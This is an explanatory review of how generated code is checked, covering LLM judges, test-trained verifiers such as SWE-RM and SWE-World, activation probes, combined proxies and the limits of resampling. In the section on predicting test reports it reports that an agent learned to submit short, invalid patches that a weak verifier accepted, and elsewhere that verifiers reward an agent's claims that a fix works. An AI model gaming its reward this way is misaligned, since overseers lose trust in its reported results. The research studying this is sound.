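The models may be better at reviewing code in general than these figures suggest. In an ordinary collection of programs, a judge can do fairly well by noticing that a task is difficult or that the author is weak. Neither clue helps here, because both implementations in a pair answer the same request and come from the same model. Capable agents wrote the incorrect implementations, which they had usually tested and treated as finished, so few obvious mistakes remained. Each request was also one that the model writing the code sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

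GPT-4-turbo had a J of 0.22 on Java functions, but it judged a mixture of easy and hard tasks, and many of the functions came from much weaker models. Its score is therefore not evidence that judges have got worse since.

The reviewers also did not see the hidden tests that decided the official verdict, and Cuadron and Gupta do not say whether the reviewers saw the specifications of earlier requests. Those specifications matter because some implementations counted as wrong only for breaking an earlier feature. In a project called cleo, request 8 added three decorators, which are labels placed above a Python function to change how the program treats it. Two of them could each register a command when used alone. Request 9 asked for the three to work together and did not mention using one alone. GPT-5.6 found that the decorators were new, concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract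 to preserve", and rewrote them so that they no longer worked alone. The new feature passed its test, but two tests from request 8 failed. A reviewer who had only request 9 would have had little reason to object. Four of the other nine models made the same mistake on their first attempt.

In about 24% of failures across all the chains, only earlier features broke. A model that re-examined doubtful cases attributed about 17% of failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. If the wrong implementations in the review included both kinds of failure in the same proportions, with no overlap, a reviewer that missed all of them but judged everything else correctly would still have a J of about 0.6. Missing information and faulty labels could therefore explain part of the poor result, but not a best score as low as 0.15.

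### What a weak reviewer is worth

About 91% of submissions in the chains caused no new failure. If Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 100 of them with the error rates from the experiment, it would reject about nine, including seven correct submissions. The share of accepted submissions that were correct would rise only from 91% to 93%. This estimate is rough because ordinary submissions are not matched pairs, but it shows that a J of 0.15 adds little when most submissions are already correct.

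A reliable verdict would help more. After each request that failed the hidden tests, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent that verification had failed, without giving a reason, and allowed one round of repair. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59% on average. Some repairs caused new damage, and the share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Naming the failing tests worked better. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its misses in one round when given the names, compared with 16.8% when given only the bare message.

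False alarms reduce this benefit. In another experiment, each chain ran as a single conversation. A simulated supervisor reported every failure but also rejected some correct submissions at random.

| Supervisor | Chains completed, GPT-5.6 | Chains completed, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% |
| No false alarms | 60% | 64% |
| Rejects 1 in 10 correct submissions | 58% | 64% |
| Rejects 1 in 2 correct submissions | 47% | 53% |

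Claude Opus 5.5's false rejection rate of 8% would do little harm by this measure, but the model would report only 23% of the failures. GPT-6 Astra's false rejection rate of 58% is higher than any tested in the experiment, and the model would also miss 40% of the failures.

### Hiding the code from the judge

The code itself can mislead the judge, so one possible remedy is to show the model only the specification, an input and the program's output. In an example from Tambon and Papadakis, a program must output whether Alice or Bob wins a coin game. For one small input, it wrongly output Bob. A model given the specification and the code followed the program's logic, arrived at Bob and approved the program. When given only the specification, the input and the answer "Bob", the model worked out that Alice should have won.

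Their method, TRAILS, applies this idea in five steps:

1. A language model reads the specification and lists different situations that the program should handle.
2. It writes inputs for each situation, and TRAILS runs the program on them. If the program crashes, the model tries to repair the input, and TRAILS discards the input if the repairs fail.
3. TRAILS removes inputs that run the same lines of code and keeps up to three per situation. With three situations, this leaves at most nine.
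4. A language model sees the specification, one input and the program's output, and decides whether the output is right.
5. The share of favourable verdicts is the program's score, and TRAILS accepts the program if the score reaches a threshold.

In step 4 the model checks an answer instead of producing one, which is often easier. For example, checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it. But some outputs are no easier to check than to compute. To confirm that 4,172 is the smallest possible number of moves in a puzzle, the judge more or less has to solve it.

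Tambon and Papadakis tested TRAILS on two sets of contest problems with three open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. They measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for random verdicts. TRAILS scored up to 39% higher, in relative terms, than a judge that read the code and reasoned step by step. It also beat HoarePrompt, a method in which the model reasons about the program's state after each step without running it, and its verdicts changed less from one run to the next.

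TRAILS discards inputs that crash a program, so it may miss a program that wrongly crashes on a valid input, although it does reject a program if it repeatedly fails to find any input that works. Nine inputs will also miss most rare faults. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best in their own experiments, which may make the results look slightly better than they would on new data. Contest programs turn one piece of text into another, so their behaviour is easy to show to a judge, but a change to a large project may affect a database, a screen or a file, and the judge would need a description of all the relevant effects. None of the three models used reasoning, so the gain could be smaller for judges that already reason well about code.

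### Reading the repository first

Another approach gives the judge more context. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an agent explores the project and writes a checklist for the task. A judge then scores each candidate patch against the checklist without running any tests. Using these scores to select among patches from Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 54.2% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, at least 3.5 percentage points more than the best alternative in the comparison.

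A checklist based on the project could include requirements that the latest request leaves out. For cleo, it might have said that each decorator must still work alone. But reading the project doesn't guarantee that the checklist will include such a requirement, since GPT-5.6 had looked at the history and treated this behaviour as unimportant. Any misreading in the checklist also affects every candidate, because all of them are scored against the same list. The 3.5-point gain comes from choosing among several patches, so it doesn't show how often the system would accept a single wrong one.

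### Agreement with people

Some studies compare judges' scores with human scores instead of test results. Zhao and colleagues cite one in which some judges' scores correlated fairly well with human scores for translating, writing and summarizing code. The value of such a result depends on how well the human raters agree with one another.

For their study of code summaries, Crupi and colleagues had planned to use existing ratings by 226 developers, but the developers hardly agreed on whether a summary covered the content of the code. Their agreement was about 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The researchers therefore recruited nine raters and gave them detailed instructions. These raters reached 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python on the same question, but only 0.58 and 0.57 on conciseness. GPT-4-turbo's scores agreed moderately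 with the raters' median scores, which was better than the agreement between its judgments of code correctness and test results.

Disagreement among human raters limits how well any judge can score when it is measured against their ratings. Suppose raters give yes-or-no verdicts on a set of programs, half of which are correct, and that all raters are equally accurate and mistakes are independent. If two raters agree with a kappa of 0.2, each is right about 72% of the time. A perfect judge would then have a kappa of only about 0.45 with either rater, the square root of 0.2. A judge with a kappa of 0.2 would agree with the raters as well as they agree with each other, but it would be wrong on about 28% of programs.

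Agreement with human raters can overstate a judge's accuracy when both overlook the same faults. Even careful reviewers may also apply standards other than correctness. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches over style, so a judge that matched them perfectly would reject some code that works.

Cuadron and Gupta did not ask people to review the BOBA-Bench implementations, so it is unknown how a human reviewer with the same information would compare with the best model's J of 0.15.

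## Verifiers trained on test results

A prompted judge relies on what it learned about code in general training. A learned verifier also trains on thousands of programs with known test results, so it can learn which features of a program are usually associated with passing. It needs tests only for the programs it trains on, so it can later score programs that have none.

### From test results to a score

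Shum and colleagues built their verifier, SWE-RM, with a method that is common for coding agents:

1. Agents attempt many tasks that have tests.
2. The researchers run the tests on each finished patch and label the attempt YES if it passes and NO if it fails.
3. They train a language model to read the full record of an attempt, including the issue, the agent's commands and the final patch, and to answer YES or NO.
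4. For a new attempt, they take the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers and calculate

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

Suppose the model gives YES a probability of 0.72, NO 0.18, and all other words together 0.10. The score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. Attempts with scores of 0.55 and 0.95 would both get a YES if the model only answered YES or NO, but the scores also show which attempt is more likely to be correct.

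A verifier trained on test results learns to predict the test verdict, including the tests' mistakes. Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are wrong. If that share were the same at every score and every failing patch were wrong, a patch with a perfectly calibrated 0.90 chance of passing would have about an 80% chance of being correct (0.90 × 0.89).

Consistent test mistakes harm a verifier more than scattered ones. If a few tests demand a function name that the issue never mentions, the verifier usually can't distinguish these tasks from fair ones, so the wrong labels mostly add noise to its scores. But if tests regularly miss one kind of fault, the verifier learns to accept that fault. Shum and colleagues dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, because such tasks often have unfair tests or vague descriptions. This removes some tests that are too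 strict but none that are too lenient. They also describe labelling attempts by the tests that the fix should turn from fail to pass, so a patch that fixes the issue but breaks something else could still be labelled YES.

### SWE-RM

Shum and colleagues collected over 400,000 attempts by two Qwen3-Coder models (Flash and Max) and Claude Sonnet 4. About 100,000 of these attempts, from roughly 170 repositories, were usable. Two earlier verifiers, from the SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym projects, were each trained on about 3,000 attempts from 10 or 11 repositories.

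To test selection, the researchers had an agent make 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and SWE-RM picked one attempt per task. Its choices raised the share of tasks solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. The researchers had compared training methods on the same 500 tasks, so gains on new tasks may be somewhat smaller.

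Verifiers got better at selecting patches as their training data grew to about 25,000 attempts, but improved little after that. Those trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes chose worse when given more candidates, because each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong patch to get a very high score. More training data also improved calibration. A verifier trained on 500 attempts had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

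The researchers also varied the ratio of YES to NO labels while keeping the amount of data fixed. These are the results for attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max:

| YES to NO | AUC | Calibration error | Tasks solved by selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

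Selection varied by only 2.4 points, with no clear trend, while the calibration error more than quadrupled. The base rate probably explains much of this. At a ratio of 1:8, 11% of the training attempts are successes, but Qwen3-Coder-Max solves 67% of the tasks. A verifier trained on that mix will give scores that are far too low, and the gap between the two rates, 0.56, is close to the measured error of 0.541, though the match is looser at other ratios. Selection can stay stable because the same attempt still ranks highest when all the scores are too low.

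The verifier is also limited by how much text it can read at once. With a window of 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the attempts, and selection solved 67.4% of tasks, hardly better than a single attempt. With 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and selection solved 74.4%.

### Why two equally good selectors trained agents differently

Selection depends only on which attempt at a task gets the highest score, while AUC is computed over every pair of a passing and a failing attempt, including pairs from different tasks. A verifier can therefore have a high AUC but select poorly, or the reverse.

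Verifiers with similar AUCs can differ widely in how well they select patches. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the older SWE-Gym verifier had an AUC of 0.776 and SWE-RM had 0.783, but selection with the SWE-Gym verifier solved 51.2% of tasks, compared with 62.0% for SWE-RM. One wrong patch with a very high score can make selection fail on a task but barely changes the AUC. Part of the AUC may also come from recognizing easy tasks, which doesn't help a verifier choose between patches for the same task. The SWE-Gym verifier's context window of 32,000 tokens probably hurt its selection too.

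Reinforcement learning uses the scores of all attempts, so scoring errors matter even on attempts that don't get the top score. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers, A and B, that were almost equally good at selecting attempts, but A had a higher AUC and was better calibrated. Training an agent with A went smoothly, while training with B collapsed. Each verifier had been trained on 20,000 attempts. A's data had twice as many successes as failures and came from several models and task collections. B's data had four failures for every success, and all the attempts were by Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks from one collection. In plots of the verifiers' scores on eight tasks, A mostly separated successes from failures, but B gave many successes low scores and many failures high ones.

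Shum and colleagues argue that calibration matters because a perfectly calibrated reward changes the agent, on average, in the same way as the true verdicts would. This isn't true in general, because a verifier that gives every attempt the base rate is perfectly calibrated but provides nothing to learn from. Poor calibration also doesn't always do harm. The training algorithm in their main experiments subtracts the average reward for the 16 attempts at a task from each attempt's reward and divides by the spread, so the result is the same if every score is 0.2 too high. The collapse more likely happened because B often ranked failures above successes on the same task, but the experiment cannot settle this because A and B differed in several ways at once.

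SWE-RM worked well as a reward, especially in combination with tests. The combined reward gives a patch that passes the tests 1 plus its SWE-RM score, and a finished patch that fails only its score. Since scores run from 0 to 1, a failing patch never gets a higher reward than a passing one, but patches with the same test result can still be ranked. An agent trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 51.8% when the tests alone set the reward. The agent improved quickly at first but made weaker progress later when trained with SWE-RM's score alone, while with tests alone it improved slowly at first and levelled off early. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the agent solved 33.0% of tasks when trained with SWE-RM alone, 33.3% with tests alone, and 21.0% with a poorly calibrated verifier that had been trained on only 5,000 attempts.

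### Predicting the test report

A model can predict what the tests would print instead of answering YES or NO directly. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *SWE-World* because running a project's tests requires a working installation, and many projects are hard to install. Their reward model reasons in writing, then produces a test report, then gives a verdict of 0 or 1.

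The method's input includes the test code and a reference patch. The method therefore replaces running the tests, but it can't help a developer who has no tests.

Sun and colleagues compared the predicted verdicts with real test runs on SWE-bench Verified. Recall is the share of passing patches that the model accepts. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, which imply that about 55% of the patches passed.

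| Model | Precision | Recall | Failing patches accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-World, 72 billion parameters | 78.0% | 80.7% | 28% | 0.53 |
| SWE-World, 32 billion parameters | 77.9% | 77.0% | 27% | 0.50 |
| GLM-4.7, prompted only | 76.3% | 83.6% | 31% | 0.52 |
| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted only | 70.9% | 89.1% | 44% | 0.45 |

Special training added little, since GLM-4.7 did about as well with only a prompt. It is hard to predict what a large project will do without running it, and all four models accepted over a quarter of the failing patches even when given the tests and a correct patch.

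The predictions were still useful for selection. Using the 32-billion-parameter model to choose among eight attempts raised the share of tasks solved from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two ordinary verifiers reached 59.4% and 59.6%. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the ordinary verifiers did not see the official tests. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) used simulated test feedback in the same way with another agent and raised the share from 61.4% to 70.8%. Choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one among the eight would have given 76.2%, so the simulation achieved nearly two thirds of the possible gain.

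In a smaller experiment, written reasoning raised the accuracy of the verdicts from 57.8% to 71.2%. Reinforcement learning went smoothly when the verifier with reasoning provided the reward. With the version without reasoning, the agent's attempts became much shorter after about 20 training steps, because the agent had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the verifier wrongly accepted.

### Reading the model's activations

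The methods so far run a second model over the finished attempt. Researchers can also use signals from the model that wrote the code, or from any model whose internals they can read. The simplest signal is token probability, the average log-probability the model assigns to the program's tokens. Another is stated confidence, the model's answer when prompted to rate the program's correctness, either on a scale from "Very low" to "Very high" or as true or false.

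A linear probe looks further inside. As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A probe looks for a direction in these numbers that goes with correctness:

1. The researcher gives the model a task with a correct program, then the same task with a wrong one, and records the hidden state at the last token each time.
2. After repeating this for many tasks, the researcher subtracts the average state for wrong programs from the average for correct ones. The result is the direction.
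3. The researcher does this for every layer and keeps the layer that best separates a further set of pairs.
4. To score a new program, the researcher multiplies each number in its hidden state by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results.

Suppose each state has only two numbers, and correct programs average (3, 1) while wrong ones average (1, 2). The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, −1). A new program with the state (2, 0) scores 4 and one with (1, 1) scores 1, so the probe ranks the first higher. The scores only rank programs and are not probabilities.

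Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared these signals on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found the direction slightly differently, by taking the line along which the differences between paired states vary most. Each question offered one correct program and three wrong ones, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

| Signal | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
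|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 5–6% | 21–37% |
| Stated confidence, seven levels | 25–38% | 7–41% |
| Stated confidence, true or false | 24–41% | 7–27% |
| Linear probe | 50–56% | 41–61% |

The probe did best, but the token probabilities on BigCodeBench show a problem with the test. They identified the correct program only 5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so they consistently ranked wrong programs higher. This is probably because the correct programs were the benchmark's reference solutions, while language models wrote all the wrong ones, and models assign higher probability to text written by other models. A probe trained on such pairs could learn to recognize who wrote a program instead of whether it works.

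Ribeiro and Devanbu also had each model write ten programs per task and rank them, which removes the clue. On BigCodeBench, the probe fitted to that benchmark chose a correct program less often than a random choice did, for all four models. The tasks were so hard that a random choice was right only 1.6–7.6% of the time, so chance could explain much of this result. On HumanEval, the probe fitted to HumanEval beat a random choice for two models, tied for one and did clearly worse for the fourth (63.6% against 76.9%). Token probability, which is a more sensible signal when one model wrote all the candidates, beat the probe for two of the four models there.

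### What changes when the model or the data changes

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up study of how far a probe's success depends on how it is made. It covers 576 combinations of method, prompt, token position, fitting data, benchmark and model, with the same four models and two benchmarks. Subtracting averages instead of using the earlier method was the only choice that did better on both benchmarks.

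The best token position for reading the hidden state depended on the benchmark. In one otherwise identical setup, averaging over all the program's tokens gave 71–77% accuracy on BigCodeBench, while using only the last token gave 48–54%. On HumanEval, the average gave 50–64% and the last token 65–75%. The choice of model explained 51% of the variation in accuracy on HumanEval and 11% on BigCodeBench. Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, likewise found that the most informative layer and token differed among three models. Their method, AutoProbe, learns which hidden states to use for each model.

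Fitting probes to tasks from outside the benchmark reduced accuracy most on BigCodeBench. Average accuracy was 52% for probes fitted to BigCodeBench's own tasks, 35% for those fitted to MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, and 22% for those fitted to synthetic tasks, which is no better than guessing. On HumanEval, it fell only from 50% to 43% with MBPP+ and 42% with synthetic tasks. The study used only Python programs, so it doesn't show whether a probe would work in another programming language.

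Ribeiro and colleagues then made wrong programs by introducing a single fault into each reference solution, so the two programs in each pair differed only in that fault. A probe fitted to these pairs on BigCodeBench picked the correct program 83.3% of the time on new pairs of the same kind, but only 19.6% of the time on the benchmark's original four-way questions. Part of this drop came from choosing the wrong layer, since choosing it on the original questions raised the figure to 32.9%. That was still far below the 56.7% average for probes fitted to the original pairs.

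This result is consistent with the original probes having partly learned to recognize authorship, since the single-fault pairs contain no clue about authorship. But authorship may not be the whole explanation. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the faulty programs and added the rewritten versions to the fitting data, which restored some of that clue, accuracy on the original questions stayed at 19.0%. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest instead that telling a program from a slightly damaged copy is a different ability from judging a separately written attempt.

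Other work gives reason to doubt that models have one general internal signal for correct code. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) cites Tahimic and Cheng, who found internal directions that predict errors but none that predict correctness. It also cites an earlier study by Troshin and Chirkova, who found that code models represented syntax and variable names well but captured little about whether two programs compute the same thing.

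### New repositories and stronger writers

Internal signals can carry over to unfamiliar projects when they are used for a modest task, such as filtering out weaker attempts. In *LatentSift*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent's hidden states during 1,383 successful and 1,383 unsuccessful attempts, all from repositories outside the benchmark. Their method scores a new attempt partly by whether its states lie closer to those from successes or from failures. It discards the lower-scoring half of 16 attempts, then uses tests and an ordinary verifier to choose among the rest.

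With hidden states used for the first round of filtering, the DeepSWE agent solved 60.06% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 59.26% when its usual verifier did that filtering, and checking used 62% fewer tokens. These figures are for the whole process, so they don't show how accurate the hidden states are alone. A filter that only has to keep one good attempt among eight can also make many mistakes without hurting the final result.

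A verifier may also have to judge attempts by a model whose work was not in its training data. Shum and colleagues trained one verifier only on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, and others on attempts by the Qwen model they would judge. Selection was nearly as good with Claude's attempts, at 58.2% against 58.6% for Flash and 70.6% against 71.0% for Max, but the calibration error for Max was twice as high. Training on another model's attempts thus reduced the scores' accuracy as probabilities more than it reduced the verifier's ability to rank attempts.

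Older verifiers lowered the success rate of a stronger code-writing model. Qwen3-Coder-Max solved 67.0% of tasks with one attempt, but only 65.4% when the SWE-Gym verifier chose among 32 attempts and 66.2% when the DeepSWE verifier did. The SWE-Gym verifier had a context window of only 32,000 tokens, so it probably couldn't score most of the attempts. But the DeepSWE verifier had a window of 76,000 tokens, and when Shum and colleagues limited their own verifier to 64,000, selection still reached 70.6%. Short context windows therefore don't explain the whole failure, and narrow training data is a plausible cause of the rest.

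The best agents now solve 97% of SWE-bench Verified, which makes verifying their patches even harder. If a verifier with the error rates of SWE-World's larger model judged 100 patches, 97 of them correct, it would reject about 19 correct patches and catch two of the three wrong ones. It would do worse if a strong agent's rare mistakes were harder to spot than a weaker agent's common ones.

Verifiers can also rely on surface cues that have little to do with the code. Song and colleagues found in four collections of tasks that attempts with more steps succeeded less often, which they attribute to task difficulty and to noise that builds up over a long attempt. A verifier that reads the full record could therefore get a fair AUC just by preferring short attempts, and an agent trained on its scores could learn to stop early. Researchers can check for this by comparing the verifier with a rule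 that always picks the shortest attempt. They can also introduce one fault into a correct patch, leave the rest of the record unchanged, and see whether the score falls.

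## Combining proxies, and selecting or training code by them

A person checking generated code often has more than one proxy, such as a test run and a judge's verdict. How much a second proxy adds depends on its error rates and on whether it is wrong in the same cases as the first.

### Two signals on one program

Suppose the proxy in the earlier example is a test suite that accepts 95% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones. If 60 of 100 programs are correct, 57 correct and 16 wrong ones pass, a precision of 78%. An LLM judge given the same programs accepts 90% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones.

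Odds make it easy to combine the two results. The starting odds are 60 to 40. Each result multiplies them by its rate among correct programs divided by its rate among wrong ones:

$$\frac{0.60}{0.40}\times\frac{0.95}{0.40}\times\frac{0.90}{0.80}\approx 4.0$$

Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so the judge's approval adds only two percentage points. The table shows all four combinations for the 100 programs.

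| Tests | Judge | Correct programs | Wrong programs | Chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Accepts | 51.3 | 12.8 | 80% |
| Pass | Rejects | 5.7 | 3.2 | 64% |
| Fail | Accepts | 2.7 | 19.2 | 12% |
| Fail | Rejects | 0.3 | 4.8 | 6% |

This judge approves most programs, so its approval is weak evidence. Its rejections are rarer and halve the odds that a program is correct. A developer who requires both approvals accepts 32% of wrong programs instead of 40%, but also accepts fewer correct ones, 85.5% instead of 95%. Youden's J falls slightly, from 0.55 to 0.535, so the stricter rule is worthwhile only if shipping a bug is much worse than rechecking correct code.

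### Shared blind spots

Multiplying the odds assumes that the judge accepts wrong programs equally often whether or not they pass the tests. That is unlikely, because a wrong program that passes usually has a subtler fault than one that fails. Suppose the judge still accepts 32 of the 40 wrong programs overall, but accepts 90% of the 16 that pass. Among programs that pass the tests, it then accepts correct and wrong ones at the same rate, so its approval leaves the chance that a program is correct at 78%. If it accepts all 16, its approval lowers that chance to 76%.

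The judge's overall error rates are the same in all three cases, so an evaluator can't use them to tell what the judge adds to the tests. The evaluator has to measure the error rates on programs that have already passed the tests. BOBA-Bench came close to doing this, because agents had run tests before most of the changes under review. The best reviewer's J there was only 0.15.

Adding judges helps less than it seems to if they make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. A majority vote can even reduce precision. Suppose half of a set of programs are correct, and a judge accepts each correct one in 90% of calls. Of the wrong programs, 40% look convincing, and the judge accepts each of these in 70% of calls. It always rejects the rest. After a single call, 76% of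 accepted programs are correct. A majority vote over very many calls accepts every correct program but also every convincing wrong one, so precision falls to 71%.

When a system has many candidates to choose from, a majority vote among judges lowers the precision it can reach if the vote raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Iyengar tested this on two benchmarks that don't involve code, and found that real judges met the condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

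### What disagreement reveals

Two proxies, like two programs, can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. In the table, the tests and the judge disagree on 30.8 programs, so at least one of them must be wrong on 15.4 or more, but this number alone doesn't show which. The tests are wrong on 19 programs and the judge on 38. Both are wrong on 13.1, and comparing their verdicts can't reveal those errors because the verdicts agree.

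If a program fails the tests, the judge's approval raises its chance of being correct only from 11% to 12%. The approval could matter more with generated tests, since a program may fail them because the expected output is wrong.

Programs on which the tests and the judge disagree are also good candidates for review. Of the programs that pass the tests but that the judge rejects, 36% are wrong, compared with 20% of those that both accept. But a reviewer who reads only the disputed programs finds 3.2 of the 16 wrong programs that passed the tests. The tests and the judge both accept the other 12.8, so the reviewer should sample from that group too.

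### Tests and a trained verifier on the same patches

A second proxy can add much more when the task is to choose among candidates, because tests often leave several of them tied. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared generated tests with a trained verifier on the same patches. Its 32-billion-parameter agent solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. With 26 attempts per task, at least one was correct on 64.4% of tasks.

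The execution-based proxy used a second agent, trained to explore the project and write scripts of about ten tests. The patches that passed the most of the project's existing tests scored one point for each generated test they passed, and all other patches scored zero. The execution-free proxy was a learned verifier that scored the record of an attempt, as SWE-RM does. Selecting patches by the test-based score alone solved 43.7% of tasks, and selecting by the verifier alone solved 42.8%. As the number of attempts grew, both methods levelled off at about 30% of the possible gain.

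The tests' main weakness was that, on most tasks, fewer than 20% of them distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. Many tests passed even on the original code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Many others failed on the correct patch, mainly because the tests contained errors. "Toxic" tests, which passed wrong patches and failed correct ones, were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests on some tasks.

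The verifier's scores rarely tie, but they depend partly on how the agent describes its work. When Jain and colleagues trained a verifier on the final patch alone rather than the agent's full record, selection performance fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, although only the patch determines correctness. They conclude that the verifier relies on cues such as the agent's written thoughts. The drop doesn't prove this, because the full record also contains useful evidence, such as the output of commands. They also found that when the verifier approved a wrong SymPy patch, its attention was highest on passages where the agent reported that it had reproduced the issue and that "The fix works". This is a single example, and attention may not show what caused the verdict.

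The hybrid proxy uses each signal where the other is weak:

1. The verifier scores all the patches, and only those with the highest scores stay in the running.
2. Of these, the ones that do best on the project's existing tests go on to the next step.
3. Each remaining patch gets one point per generated test passed, plus its verifier score, which lies between 0 and 1.

The verifier score can therefore break ties but can't outweigh passing one more test. Suppose three patches pass 7, 7 and 6 generated tests and have verifier scores of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Their totals are 7.3, 7.8 and 6.9, so the second patch wins. The first step limits the damage from toxic tests, because a patch that the verifier ranks low can't win by passing them.

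| How the patch was chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Verifier alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Verifier and the project's existing tests | 47.4% |
| Hybrid without the first step | 49.8% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among 26 | 64.4% |

Tests alone gained 9.3 points over a single attempt, the verifier alone gained 8.4, and the hybrid gained 16.6, almost the sum of the two. This suggests that the two proxies fail on largely different tasks. Writing more tests was also a better use of computing time than writing more patches. Going from 16 to 21 attempts raised the hybrid's result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more rounds of test writing raised it to 49.3%.

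The hybrid still chose a wrong patch on 13.4% of tasks where a correct one was available. Jain and colleagues tested it on one fairly weak agent from 2025, and the hybrid's parts may complement each other less well on a stronger agent's mistakes.

### The first program that passes

If a model is right some of the time and a checker never accepts a wrong program, a system with enough computing power can produce correct code by generating programs until one passes the checker.

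Let p be the chance that one program is correct, t the checker's acceptance rate for correct programs and f its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Each attempt has three possible results. The program is correct and accepted with probability pt, wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f, or rejected with the remaining probability r. For the first accepted program to come at attempt k and be correct, there must be k − 1 rejections and then a correct acceptance. Adding up over all k gives

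$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} r^{k-1}\,pt=\frac{pt}{1-r}=\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

This is the checker's precision, the same ceiling that Iyengar derived for a random choice among accepted programs. The number of attempts does not appear in it. For a checker that accepts every correct program and 10% of wrong ones, the results are:

| Chance that one program is correct | Chance that the first accepted program is correct |
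|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 30% | 81% |
| 60% | 94% |

More attempts make it more likely that a program passes the checker. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct (p = 0.1), it has a 19% chance of being accepted, and the chance that a program has passed after 20 attempts is over 98%. But the first program accepted is wrong 47% of the time. A stronger model that is right 60% of the time does better with a single attempt and no checker. For the weaker model's accepted programs to be right 94% of the time, the checker could accept no more than about one in 135 wrong programs.

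False rejections also matter when the checker sometimes accepts wrong programs. If it never does, rejecting half of the correct ones only means more attempts. But with f at 0.1, every extra attempt is another chance to accept a wrong program, and at p = 0.1, halving t lowers the chance that the accepted program is correct from 53% to 36%. The ceiling disappears only when f is zero, as with a formal proof checker, and even a proof covers only what the formal specification states.

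### The 2024 experiments and later replies

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this on HumanEval and MBPP in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used each benchmark's original tests as the checker and the larger EvalPlus suites as the ground truth. For most models, they sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when a weaker model had written them. One such program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, also converted every number to an integer. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. For several models, the estimated accuracy with unlimited attempts was below GPT-4o's accuracy with one. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

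This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that tests accept a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs, because the denominator there is all wrong programs rather than all passing programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong model 80%. If all correct programs pass, along with 10% of the weak model's wrong programs and 30% of the strong model's, then 47% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 7% of the strong model's.

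The formula for the first accepted program applies to one task at a time. Across a set of tasks, programs that pass late are less reliable than those that pass early, because the easy tasks are soon finished and mostly hard ones remain. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program, and the others are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. These parameters give the following chances:

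| Attempt at which a program first passes | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 38% |

A developer can use this to work out when to give up. If a wrong program costs c times as much as a correct one is worth, and giving up costs nothing, another attempt is worthwhile only while the chance is above c/(1 + c). When c is 1, that threshold is 50% and the developer should stop after two attempts. When c is 4, the threshold is 80% and only the first attempt is worthwhile. When c is 10, the threshold is 91% and the developer shouldn't use the model at all.

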